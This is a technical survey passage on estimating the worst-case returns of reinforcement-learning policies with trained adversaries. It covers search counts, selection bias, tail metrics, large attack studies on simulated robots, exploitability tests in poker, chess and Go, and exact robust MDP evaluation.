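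The number of searches needed grows quickly as each search gets weaker. If half of all searches succeed, seven are enough to bring the chance that they all miss the failure below 1%. If only one in a hundred succeeds, it takes 459. Agreement between a few searches is therefore weak evidence that they have found the worst case. Ten searches in a row will all miss a failure about 5% of the time if each has a 26% chance of finding it.

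In random sampling, 24 searches of 200 sequences are equivalent to one search of 4,800, but with trained adversaries it matters how the search is divided. Training one adversary for longer helps if it is still improving, and restarting from a new seed helps if it has settled on a mild disturbance, so the tester should do both. Neither will find a failure that requires a disturbance the adversary's network cannot produce.

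A tester can use the results already in hand to judge whether more searches are needed. Suppose the lowest return is 400 and the next lowest is 1,500. With half as many searches, the tester would have had a 50% chance of missing the strongest adversary and reporting 1,500 or more, and twice as many might well reveal something below 400. If instead the twenty lowest returns all lie between 400 and 420, almost any half of the adversaries would have given about the same answer. More searches of the same kind are then unlikely to change the result, though it could still be wrong if all the adversaries share a weakness.

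Testers should vary the adversary's training settings as much as its seeds. Andam and colleagues attacked policies trained with PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the policy and training a PA-AD adversary. They compared a full grid of Robust Sarsa settings with random draws of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. No random draw found a stronger attack than the grid, though the larger draws came closer. A random draw of 7 settings has a 30% chance of including at least one of the strongest 5%, and a draw of 56 has a 94% chance. Random search is therefore reasonable when only a few settings can be tried, but even an attack in the strongest 5% may not bring the policy's return close to its minimum.

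### Picking the strongest adversary and scoring it again

Picking the lowest of many noisy averages, as Zhang and colleagues do with 100 to 200 adversaries, gives a result that is too low. If the returns have a standard deviation of about 354, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of 50. If 100 adversaries are equally strong and their estimates are independent and normal, the lowest score is on average 2.5 standard errors, or about 125 points, too low. The bias grows with the size of the search, from about 77 points with 10 adversaries to 162 with 1,000.

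Running the chosen adversary on new episodes removes the bias, because those episodes were not used to choose it. The new score still has sampling noise, which is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Reducing this noise takes little compute, since only one adversary needs the extra episodes. With 1,000 new episodes instead of 50, the standard error falls from 50 to 11.

Rerunning the best five adversaries is sensible, since luck in the first round may have kept the strongest one from ranking first. But choosing the lowest of the five new scores brings back a smaller version of the bias, about 13 points if the five are equally strong and each score has a standard error of 11. A third run of the chosen adversary removes this bias.

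The bias mostly disappears when one adversary is stronger than the rest by many standard errors, because luck then has little effect on which one is chosen. However, the tester cannot know whether this is the case before re-scoring.

A comparison between two results is more precise when both are measured under the same random conditions. Xu and colleagues score the original and the retrained company on the same batch of electricity demand. If two returns each have a standard deviation of 300 and a correlation of 0.8 under matched conditions, their difference has a standard deviation of 190, compared with 424 under independent conditions. The tester then needs only a fifth as many episodes for the same precision.

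### Why the average over adversaries misleads

If most of the adversaries in a test are weak, the mean return depends mostly on them. Suppose 432 adversaries attack each of two policies. Policy A gets a return of 4,000 against 426 of them and 300 against the other six. Policy B gets 3,500 against all of them. A has the higher mean, 3,949, and the higher median, but its lowest return is 300, while B's is 3,500.

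Andam and colleagues ran 432 PA-AD attacks against five policies and sorted each policy's returns from lowest to highest. A policy that some attacks caused to fail badly had the highest mean and median returns, ahead of the only policy with no catastrophic returns.

They recommend reporting the minimum together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average return over the strongest fraction α of the adversaries. For policy A, CVaR is 300 at 1% (about four adversaries), 2,991 at 5% (about 22 adversaries) and 3,484 at 10%, which is almost equal to policy B's. It rises because a larger α includes more adversaries that did little harm.

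The minimum estimates V(π), and adding adversaries can only lower it, apart from noise. The tail average shows whether many adversaries got close to the minimum or only one did, and it is less sensitive to a single lucky score. But it also depends on the set of adversaries, and adding a few hundred weak ones to the grid raises it. Tail averages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same set of attacks.

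### A test with 2,328 attackers

The study by Andam and colleagues is the largest such test described here. They report that earlier evaluations typically used 30 to 200 learned attackers per policy, and that those papers often omit the settings they searched. Their own test uses 2,328 and covers six defences on three simulated robots.

| Attack | Settings varied | Combinations | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
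| Robust Sarsa | Learning rate, robust coefficient, speed of target updates | 144 | 432 |
| SA-RL | Two learning rates, bonus for random actions, output design, initial noise | 200 | 600 |
| PA-AD | Two learning rates, bonus for random actions, activation function, limit on update size | 432 | 1,296 |

Each total is three times the number of combinations, so the 2,328 attackers cover 776 combinations. The learning rates for PA-AD run from 0.0001 to 0.01.

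The earlier finding that the strongest settings against one defence are often weak against another comes from the 432 PA-AD settings. For each of six defences, Andam and colleagues listed the strongest 5%, or about 22 settings. They compared the lists in pairs by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and found low similarities. Two lists that share 11 settings have a similarity of 0.33, while two random lists would share about one setting and have a similarity near 0.03.

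Part of the low overlap may be noise. If a hundred settings are almost equally strong against a policy, the 22 that rank highest are a matter of chance, and two lists can differ even though the same settings work against both defences. A direct measure would be how much the return rises when a tester takes the settings that work best against one defence and uses them against another.

The next table gives the lowest score any attacker of each type achieved. SA-ATLA is Zhang and colleagues' alternating training. Radial trains against an upper bound on the loss a false observation could cause. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return, and Advis estimates it from ordinary training episodes.

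| Robot and budget | Defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, 0.15 | SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| | Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| | SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
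| | Radial | 3,487 | 859 | 888 | 937 |
| | SA-ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| | WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| | Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | 1,569 | 1,642 |
| Two-legged walker, 0.05 | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| | Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| | SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
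| | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Robust Sarsa had the fewest attackers but found the lowest score in 10 of the 18 rows. SA-RL found it in seven, and PA-AD in only one, although PA-AD had more than half of all the attackers. For PA-ATLA on the walker, a tester who used only SA-RL would have reported 4,701, at least 3,077 points above the true worst case. Adding PA-AD would still have left an error of more than 2,100 points. Even a hundred more SA-RL seeds might not have found a score as low as Robust Sarsa's.

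Advis has the highest minimum on all three robots, but the way the defences were tuned and scored complicates that ranking. In the last round of tuning each defence, Andam and colleagues ran the remaining candidates against the full set of learned attacks and kept the one with the best robust performance. They then scored the winners on the same attacks. This favours candidates whose weaknesses these attackers missed. Re-scoring the attackers on new episodes does not remove the effect, but training new attackers after choosing the candidate would. All six defences went through this selection, so it inflates all their scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

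Their other choice is to report each score as an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes, whereas J(π, ν) is an average over all of them. The two can differ widely. Suppose a robot falls early and earns 300 in three quarters of its episodes, and walks to the end and earns 5,000 in the rest. The interquartile mean is 300 and the ordinary mean is 1,475. The standard deviation is 2,035, close to the 2,097 that Andam and colleagues report for SA-Reg on the walker under SA-RL, where the score is 401. If the proportions are reversed, the interquartile mean is 5,000 because it leaves out all the falls, while the ordinary mean is 3,825. A test of the worst case should therefore also include the ordinary mean.

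Attacking the six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, not counting the tuning of the defences. That is about 1,380 hours per defence, or 36 minutes per attacker if each of the 2,328 ran once for each defence. A 64-core machine would need more than five days for one robot. This is a lot of compute for a single paper but a modest amount for a controller that a company plans to put on real hardware.

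### One defence, two very different results

WocaR-RL has the lowest minimum of the six defences on every robot in the table. Liang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, presented it as state of the art under strong attacks. The new test used many more attackers, but it also attacked different policies, so its results alone don't show that the 2022 tests were too weak to find the method's weaknesses.

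Andam and colleagues wrote their own version of WocaR-RL and trained it from scratch. Part of the method estimates which actions an adversary could force on the policy. For this estimate, the original code assumes a disturbance of 0.01 on every robot, while the new version gradually raises it to the robot's full budget, which is up to 15 times as large. The 2022 paper also describes a weight that focuses training on the states where a bad action does the most damage. Andam and colleagues found that the original code omits this weight, but their description of the new version includes it. They also used a later release of the simulator and chose the training settings from their own grid.

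The low scores could therefore come from a better search, a worse policy, or both. To separate them, a tester could run the 2,328 attackers against the policies that Liang and colleagues trained. This is difficult because the older saved policies load only in their original code, which depends on unmaintained versions of the simulator. Including an ordinary PPO policy in the table would also have helped, by showing whether the new version of WocaR-RL adds any robustness.

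### What other 2026 papers do

Other recent tests are much smaller. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) freezes each trained policy, optimizes one adversary against it, and averages the returns over five training runs. On a task where a hopper must stay upright, the paper's method averages 190 with a standard deviation of 191. With only one adversary per policy, readers can't tell how much of that spread comes from differences between the policies and how much from failed adversary searches.

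Their table of results also includes a policy trained without an adversary. They give it no adversarial score, on the grounds that it has no adversary, and print its ordinary training result in the same column. But one can train a new adversary against any frozen policy, however that policy was trained. On the task of making a two-legged walker run, this policy scores 261 without an attack and the RARL policy scores 258 under attack, so we can't tell from these scores which is more robust.

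In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) train strategies for two-player games with hidden information, such as the card game Goofspiel and a 5-by-5 version of Battleship. For each saved strategy, they freeze one player and train ten opponents against it with PPO for 3,000 updates each, score every opponent over 100,000 games, and keep the strongest. They repeat this for the other player and add the two results, which gives a lower limit on how much the players could gain by switching to their best strategies.

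With this many games, selection bias is negligible. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the standard error is at most about 0.003, so choosing the best of ten adds no more than 0.005. Whether to report the strongest search or the average matters much more. For one strategy in 13-card Goofspiel, the strongest opponents give a total of 0.168 and the average opponents give 0.093, so reporting the average would make the strategy look almost twice as hard to exploit. Holeček and Lisý also say their figures are comparable only with others obtained with the same search budget.

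| Study | Adversaries per test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One | Mean over five training runs |
| Xu and colleagues | One per company; repeats optional | Largest gain by any company |
| Holeček and Lisý | Ten per player | Strongest of the ten, then mean over ten training runs |
| Andam and colleagues | 2,328 per defence (776 settings, three seeds) | Lowest interquartile mean |

Holeček and Lisý add a check that catches some failed searches. A player's best response must earn at least as much as the player's current strategy. If the newly trained opponent earns less than the frozen strategy earns in the same seat, the search has failed, and the low figure does not mean that the frozen strategy is hard to exploit. None of their results failed this check when they used the strongest of the ten opponents. When they used the average of the ten, only the 0.093 above, the lowest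 figure in that table, failed, in two of its ten training runs.

The check also works in disturbance games and takes almost no extra computation. The tester scores the frozen policy once against its old training adversary and once with no disturbance. Both are allowed adversaries, since any budget permits doing nothing, so a best response must lower the return at least as far as either of them. If a newly trained adversary does not, its training has failed. The tester should keep the old adversary in the pool of candidates so that a failed search cannot make the reported worst case milder. The tester should still report the failure, because it shows that the settings or the training time were inadequate.

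Passing the check is weak evidence, because even a new adversary that beats the old one can be far from the worst case. In the electricity study, Xu and colleagues found that no company could gain more than 1.27% by retraining, and they treat the result as close to an equilibrium. But they retrained with the same algorithm and form of bid as in the original training, and in the simpler market with a known best profit, that combination ended 3.26% short of that profit. The two markets differ, but a search that can miss 3% of the available profit cannot rule out a gain larger than 1.27%.

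## What newly trained adversaries have found

The six attacks by Li and colleagues reversed the ranking of ordinary and adversarially trained policies on three of four robots. The results also show how much more damage each stronger attack does. The table labels the adversarially trained policies "robust."

| Robot and budget | Policy | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
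|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| | Robust | 2,101 | 2,058 | 3,156 | 2,225 | 1,001 | 1,032 | 1,799 |
| Two-legged walker, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| | Robust | 2,095 | 1,815 | 2,360 | 1,944 | 1,360 | 1,270 | 1,460 |
| Two-legged runner, 0.15 | Ordinary | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
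| | Robust | 1,412 | 1,363 | 1,359 | 1,402 | 1,230 | 1,079 | 1,216 |
| Four-legged robot, 0.15 | Ordinary | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| | Robust | 1,709 | 2,026 | 1,976 | 1,839 | 1,661 | 1,648 | 1,675 |

On the four-legged robot, random noise lowered the ordinary policy's return by 52 points, or 1%. The MAD attack, which looks for the largest change in action, lowered it to 1,768. The two learned adversaries, SA-RL and PA-AD, lowered it to −1,398 and −3,107. A tester who tried only random noise would have overestimated the worst-case return by at least 8,436 points. The true worst case may also be well below −3,107, because PA-AD lowered the return by 1,709 points more than SA-RL, and the gains from stronger attacks should shrink as a search nears the worst case.

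On the walker, random noise, the critic attack and MAD all left the ordinary policy within 4% of its undisturbed return, but Robust Sarsa reduced the return to 1,062 and PA-AD reduced it to 336. The close agreement among the first three attacks was not good evidence of robustness, because none of them trains anything on the frozen policy.

No single attack was the strongest on every robot. SA-RL cut the hopper's score to 79, while PA-AD cut it only to 823. SA-RL was also stronger on the runner, but PA-AD lowered the scores more on the other two robots. A tester who had seen only the four-legged robot's results might have chosen PA-AD for the hopper too, and would then have overestimated its worst-case score by at least 744 points.

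The robust policies barely reacted to any of the attacks on the four-legged robot. Their returns lay between 1,648 and 2,026, compared with 1,709 without disturbance. Either the policies are robust or all six attacks failed. At least one attack on the hopper did fail, since the critic attack raised the return from 2,101 to 3,156, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1,001. The robust policies had also trained against false observations, which may have removed the failures that such attacks find and left others in place. The attacks proved that the ordinary policy is fragile by reducing its return to −3,107, but they proved only that the robust policy's worst-case return is 1,648 or lower.

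### Swapping adversaries between training runs

A tester with several trained policies can look for errors without training anything new. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, the researchers trained policies for the hopper, the runner and the four-legged robot against an adversary that adds its own command to each motor. The code limits the policy's commands to between −1 and 1 and separately limits the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25, so a policy cannot cancel the disturbance by keeping its own commands at the maximum.

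Each training run started from a different random seed and produced one policy and one adversary. The researchers then tested the policies for 20 episodes against the adversaries from other runs. The policies did well against their own adversaries and very badly against the others.

The first result is the one a paper would normally report at the end of training. All the adversaries had the same budget, so each is allowed against every policy. If a policy returned 3,000 against its own adversary and 800 against another, its inner-maximization error would be at least 2,200.

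An adversary trained against a different policy does more harm than one trained against this policy. The researchers explain this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to push north all the time. A south wind from an adversary trained in another run then adds to that push and topples the robot. The robot may even become unstable in still air because it keeps pushing north.

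Swapping adversaries between ten training runs takes little computation, since the 100 pairings need only 2,000 episodes at 20 each. But passing this test is weak evidence of robustness, because the policy meets only adversaries that learned to beat other policies. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* also distinguishes between swapped and newly trained adversaries, and trains new ones against each policy.

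Policies trained against three adversaries at once still performed well against adversaries from another run. This is encouraging, but there are two reasons for doubt. Each reported score is an average over the other run's three adversaries, which can hide a strong one. For example, returns of 3,000, 3,000 and 600 average 2,200. The three adversaries also shared a fixed number of training steps, so each got about a third of the training that a single adversary would get.

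The researchers acknowledge that the three adversaries may simply be weaker, but reply that the policies also coped better with unfamiliar friction. On the hopper, policies trained against three adversaries averaged 1,598 in these tests, compared with 913 for those trained against one. The improvement was much smaller on the four-legged robot, 3,272 against 3,206. The adversaries could not have produced most of these changes to the physics, so the tests cannot show how strong the adversaries were. Training a new adversary against each policy would have been a more direct test.

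### One dedicated adversary per policy

Some recent papers on force disturbances include such a test. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains each player with five critics instead of the usual two to make training more stable. Its final test uses one adversary per frozen policy and takes the mean over five training runs. RACER (Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test. The test is more important for RACER because the method penalizes the training adversary when the robot is already close to falling, so that adversary isn't trained to find the worst case.

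The next table combines the scores from the two papers. RARL is the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the training updates, CAT strengthens the adversary on a schedule, and QARL starts with an adversary that acts partly at random and gradually makes it more rational.

| Method | Pole swing-up | Hopper hop | Walker run | Runner run | Hopper stand | Pole balance |
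|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 | 14 | 258 | 268 | 153 | 498 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 | 15 | 233 | 227 | 135 | 238 |
| CAT | 0 | 10 | 229 | 193 | 144 | 301 |
| QARL | 111 | 9 | 254 | 293 | 145 | 498 |
| UACER | 335 | 97 | 342 | 313 | – | – |
| RACER | – | – | 300 | 310 | 190 | 499 |

Both papers report the same scores, to three decimal places, for the four older methods on the walker and runner tasks. It therefore appears that the two new methods were run on the same test, although the 2026 table leaves out UACER. UACER did better on the walker, and the two were almost equal on the runner.

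It is hard to say how much of this is noise, because the 2025 paper labels the spread around each score a standard error and the 2026 paper labels the same numbers standard deviations. On the walker, RARL's score is 258 ± 50. If the spreads are standard deviations, UACER's lead of 84 points over RARL is 3.7 times the lead's standard error, which is convincing. If the spreads are standard errors, the lead is only 1.7 times its standard error. RACER's lead of 42 points is at most 1.4 times its standard error either way.

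Failed searches could also explain a lead of this size, and training a single adversary per policy cannot reveal them. If five policies all have a true worst case of 250, but one of the five adversaries learns badly and leaves its policy at 450, the measured mean rises by 40 points, about the size of RACER's lead.

The adversary's starting point also matters. Wu and colleagues write that they train a "dedicated adversary", but elsewhere that they "continue to train" one, so it is unclear whether they started from scratch. If the adversary starts from its state at the end of the original training, it may settle on the same mild disturbance as before. They also don't report how long they trained it.

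On the pole-balancing task, trained adversaries did almost no harm. RARL, QARL and RACER all scored about 498 against their adversaries, and a policy trained without an adversary scored 498 when nothing disturbed it. The adversary's maximum force, 0.005 compared with 1.0 on the other robots, may have been too small to matter, or the search for a harmful disturbance may have failed. With changed masses and friction and no adversary, QARL averaged only 295 on the same task, so taking 498 as its worst case would badly overestimate how well it copes with ordinary simulator errors.

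MixedNE-LD and CAT scored much lower on that task, but their training adversaries acted through the policy's own controls instead of pushing the pole. If the final adversaries did the same, the scores in that column were measured under different adversary budgets and can't be compared.

The two zeros on the swing-up task are the only scores in the table that must equal the robust value, because the return on this task cannot be negative. They may not be evidence of the adversary's skill, though. MixedNE-LD earned almost no return on the task throughout training, so the adversary had little return to reduce.

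One adversary per policy can therefore expose a policy that collapses or support a large difference, such as UACER's score of 97 compared with 15 or less on the hopping task. For that difference to be false, the searches against all five UACER policies would have to fail in a similar way. One adversary per policy cannot support a difference of 40 points or show how far any score is above the true worst case.

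### Learned opponents in poker, chess and Go

The idea of testing a fixed policy with a dedicated opponent is older in two-player games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) cite a 2003 thesis by Bowling for the observation that fixing one player turns the game into an ordinary single-player problem.

Two-player no-limit poker has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling's local best response approximates one by inferring from the frozen program's bets which cards the program is likely to hold and looking a short way ahead. It values each option as if the program will call from then on. According to Timbers and colleagues, the method beat a surprising number of winners of the annual computer poker competition.

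Giving the method more bet sizes sometimes made it do worse, although the longer list included every option on the shorter one. Unlike a perfect search, a search that relies on rough estimates can do worse with extra options, because each one is another chance to overrate a bad bet.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker rule of thumb with a neural network that learns by playing against the frozen opponent, and combined it with a tree search over possible moves. They compared the two methods on simple strategies whose true losses are known. The losses below are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), summed over both seats.

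| Frozen strategy | True loss | Local best response | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Picks at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Local best response does well against the strategy that always calls, because it assumes its opponent will always call. It doesn't plan the several steps needed to beat the random strategy, so it misses more than a third of the possible winnings there. The learned opponent misses almost a third of the winnings against the strategy that always calls. A tester who ran both and kept the better result would be within about 1% of the true loss in every row.

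Timbers and colleagues then trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move, and used it as the victim. In chess, the learned opponent beat a version with 50,000 training updates but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. They think it never found a first win and so had nothing to learn from. An adversary has the same difficulty with the robot that falls only after 20 pushes in one direction.

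The victim chess program was not a strong player. With its search switched on, it could beat level 5 of the Stockfish engine but no higher level, so the failed attack is poor evidence that it had no weaknesses. Higher levels of Stockfish might well have scored better against it than the opponent trained to beat it, and a tester loses nothing by including existing strong players in the pool of adversaries.

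In Go, the learned opponent succeeded against a much stronger victim, which won every game against the established programs Pachi and GNU Go using only its network's first choice of move. The learned opponent found a highly effective exploit however much search the victim used, although finding it took longer when the victim searched more.

The opponent exploited the automatic scoring. It kept playing until the board was almost full, and the victim then passed because its network rated the position a certain win. The opponent passed too, which ended the game, and the automatic scoring gave it the win. Human players would have removed the dead stones first and given the game to the victim. In one position, further search cut the victim's estimate of its chances from 1.0 to 0.23, but it passed anyway because the search had already spent so much of its effort on that move. How serious this failure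 is depends on how the program will be used, since it would lose real games under automatic scoring but hardly any against people.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained new opponents against saved versions of Solly, a program that plays small versions of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits in the players' hands. They trained a separate opponent for each seat, for a million steps each. In the three-player game, the new opponents earned about 1.0 per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2.

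The decline could mean that Solly became harder to exploit or that its weaknesses became harder to find. Dewey and colleagues also tried an opponent with layers four times as large, and it earned no more than the smaller one. They take this to confirm that the smaller network was big enough. The evidence is weak, because both opponents used the same learning algorithm and could have missed the same weakness. Dewey and colleagues rightly call their estimate a lower bound on how exploitable Solly is.

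Solly also faced experts who had played the game for high stakes on Wall Street. In the two-player game, the experts won $4 per 100 hands against Solly and the trained opponent won $12. The experts' figure comes from 100 hands and has a standard error of $10, so the test is too small to show whether the experts or the trained opponent exploited Solly better.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

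The adversaries of Gleave and colleagues needed less than 3% of their victims' training time and often won in strange ways. In one humanoid game, the victim has to get past a blocking opponent. According to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, some adversaries made the victim lose its balance just by falling over and curling into a ball. This strategy would be weak against most players, but the victim had trained extensively in self-play against capable opponents and had probably never faced one lying on the floor.

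Gleave and colleagues then trained the victim further against the adversary that had beaten it. The retrained victim resisted that adversary but lost to a new one trained against it, and it also did worse against normal opponents. Testing only against the old adversary would have shown a large gain in robustness. Guo and colleagues later retrained victims in the same way but tested them only against adversaries that had learned to beat the original victims, so their results don't show whether the retrained victims would survive a new attack.

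The 2022 paper on population-based training also ran this attack in two small games, one of them Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. In Laser Tag, the researchers trained three adversaries against each of five self-play victims. Some victims were much harder to beat than others, and after 20 million steps the adversaries got worse on average. Scoring only the final version of each adversary would therefore have understated the harm, so a tester should save versions throughout training and score the best again on new games.

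In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and tries to keep an aggressor from finding out. The attack failed in the original game but succeeded after the researchers added a channel that let the players send each other one of 50 tokens, although the messages did not affect either player's movement. An adversary playing the defender then earned almost twice as much as the self-play defender, while one playing the aggressor needed about 20 million steps just to match self-play.

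The researchers think this supports the idea that policies with more inputs are easier to attack. If so, tests on small robots may understate how easily an adversary can beat a policy with hundreds of inputs.

### How an opponent differs from a bounded disturbance

An opponent in a game can affect the victim only by making legal moves, so it can't push the victim's motors or falsify its sensors. But those moves can be as large and strange as the rules allow, while a disturbance adversary must stay close to normal conditions at every step. The researchers who studied population-based training suggest that opponents therefore have a wider variety of possible strategies than disturbance adversaries do. If so, the worst opponent is probably harder to find than the worst small disturbance, and a handful of searches would be weaker evidence in a game than in a disturbance problem.

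Setting a disturbance budget to zero also gives the undisturbed return as a reference. A two-player game has no such setting, because someone has to play the other side. If the game is symmetric and zero-sum, however, the best robust value is known to be zero, because neither player has an advantage and a perfect policy never loses on average. A policy that loses an average of 0.3 per game to some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.3. In a disturbance game, the best possible robust value is usually unknown.

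Worst-case returns are also less informative in chess or Go than in robotics. A strong chess program that loses to one line of play has the same worst case as a program that always resigns, so Timbers and colleagues also look at how much training the opponent needs before it can win. A robot's return can take any value between those of a good run and a fall, so its worst case distinguishes policies that stumble from policies that collapse.

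### Whether the adversaries are unrealistically strong

Unlike wind or sensor noise, a learned adversary trains against a frozen policy for as long as the tester likes and often has access to the full state of the simulation. Li and colleagues note that strong malicious attacks are comparatively rare in practice. On this view, the ordinary four-legged policy's score of 5,329 under random noise is a better guide to its performance in use than its −3,107 under PA-AD.

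The objection is partly valid when nobody is trying to make the policy fail. The robot described earlier falls under one of 1,024 equally likely push sequences. At 100 walks a day, random pushes would make it fall about every ten days, which its owner would want to know. A robot that falls under only one sequence in a million would fall about once in 27 years. A tester can estimate these rates by running the policy under random disturbances, and should report them next to the worst case.

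Real disturbances are seldom independent from one moment to the next. A steady wind keeps pushing from the same side, and a miscalibrated sensor is wrong in the same direction all day. Independent random pushes almost never come from the same side 20 times in a row. Random noise is therefore a poor model of real disturbances, and a search for the worst case can find failures that steady, ordinary conditions would also cause.

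The objection is much weaker when someone might gain from the policy's failure. The adversaries in the humanoid games needed only to play against the victim many times. The swap test suggests that an attacker may not need even that, because adversaries trained against different policies still did great harm.

If an adversary pushes harder than any wind the robot will meet, the tester should lower the maximum force and search again. Weakening the search instead, by cutting training time or hiding part of the state, gives a worst-case estimate that depends on how badly the search went, and nobody can say which real conditions it describes.

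## Checking the estimate against exact solutions and certified bounds

Newly trained adversaries bound the robust value only from above. A tester can check their result in two ways. One is to run the same adversary code on a problem whose robust value is already known. The other is to compute a certified lower bound L, a number proved to lie at or below V(π) whatever the adversary does. L and the found worst case then bracket the robust value, and the width of the bracket limits the inner-maximization error:

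L ≤ V(π) ≤ J(π, ν̂), so ε(π) ≤ J(π, ν̂) − L

### Problems small enough to solve exactly

Suppose a game has finitely many states and actions and is rectangular, and the adversary, which researchers often call nature, chooses the transition probabilities. A computer can then find V(π) exactly by working backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Give every state at the final step its terminal reward, or zero if it has none.
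2. Go back one step. For each state x and action a, find the allowed transition probabilities that make the step's reward plus the value of the next state lowest on average.
3. Average these results over the policy's action probabilities in state x. This gives the robust value of x at that step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the first step, then average over the starting states.

In symbols, with 𝒫(x, a) for the set of allowed transition probabilities,

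Vₜ(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) min over P in 𝒫(x, a) of Σ_y P(y) [ r(x, a, y) + Vₜ₊₁(y) ]

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) states this recursion for a fixed policy. Solving it one step at a time is valid only because of rectangularity. The minimum is inside the average over actions, so the adversary chooses after seeing the policy's action. An adversary that has to commit before the policy draws its action is weaker, so the exact answer has to come from the version of the recursion that matches the adversary under test.

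Hafsi and colleagues limit how far nature's distribution can be from the simulator's in Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With finitely many states, step 2 is then a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly.

For example, suppose an action leaves a robot upright with probability 0.8 and stumbling with probability 0.2. The future value is 10 if the robot is upright, 6 if it is stumbling and 0 if it has fallen. Stumbling is one unit away from both upright and fallen, which are two units apart. Nature may move probability by an average distance of up to 0.5 units. Without interference, the action is worth 9.2. Nature does the most damage per unit by moving the 0.2 from stumbling to fallen, which uses 0.2 units. It uses the remaining 0.3 units to move 0.15 from upright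 to fallen. The robot is then upright with probability 0.65 and fallen with probability 0.35, so the action is worth 6.5.

An exact solution also shows at which states and actions an adversary falls short. The adversary's gap at a state and action is the expected reward plus robust next value under its choice, minus the same quantity under nature's best choice. Hafsi and colleagues prove that the adversary's total shortfall is the expected sum of its gaps over an episode in which it chooses the disturbances. If rewards are discounted, the gaps are discounted in the same way.

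The machine with the shutdown adversary confirms this. Its robust value is 5.263. An adversary that uses p = 0.05 instead of 0.1 has a gap of 0.9 × 0.05 × 5.263 = 0.237 at every step while the machine runs. The discounted number of running steps against this adversary is 6.897, and multiplying it by the gap gives 1.63, the same error as before. A bad choice in a state that the adversary never reaches adds nothing to the formula's total.

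One of the paper's test problems, a betting game, is a good first case for adversary code. The state is the number of heads in the last ten coin tosses. The player bets that the next count will be higher, bets that it will be lower, or abstains. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong bet or a tie loses 1, and abstaining earns 0. There are 11 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, so exact evaluation takes at most 330 small linear programs.

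With a fair coin and a Wasserstein budget of 2, the best robust policy abstains in every state, so the best robust value is 0. Even the safest bet, that the next count will be above 0, has no expected profit once nature moves half of the probability to a count of 0, which takes a budget of about 1.9. If an adversary trained against any policy in this game with a budget of 2 finds a worst case clearly above 0, it has missed the true worst case.

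### Unknown numbers that many states share

The recursion fails when the same unknown quantity affects several states, as a robot's torso weight does. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that even evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general.

A small construction shows why. Let u₁ to uₙ be unknown numbers between 0 and 1 that must satisfy a list of linear constraints. An episode picks one of them at random, say uᵢ, and puts the policy through two trials. The policy passes the first with probability uᵢ and the second with probability 1 − uᵢ, and earns 1 if it passes both. The return is

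J = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ (1 − uᵢ)

This is zero only if every uᵢ is 0 or 1. Deciding whether the robust value is zero therefore requires deciding whether the constraints have a solution of only zeros and ones, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

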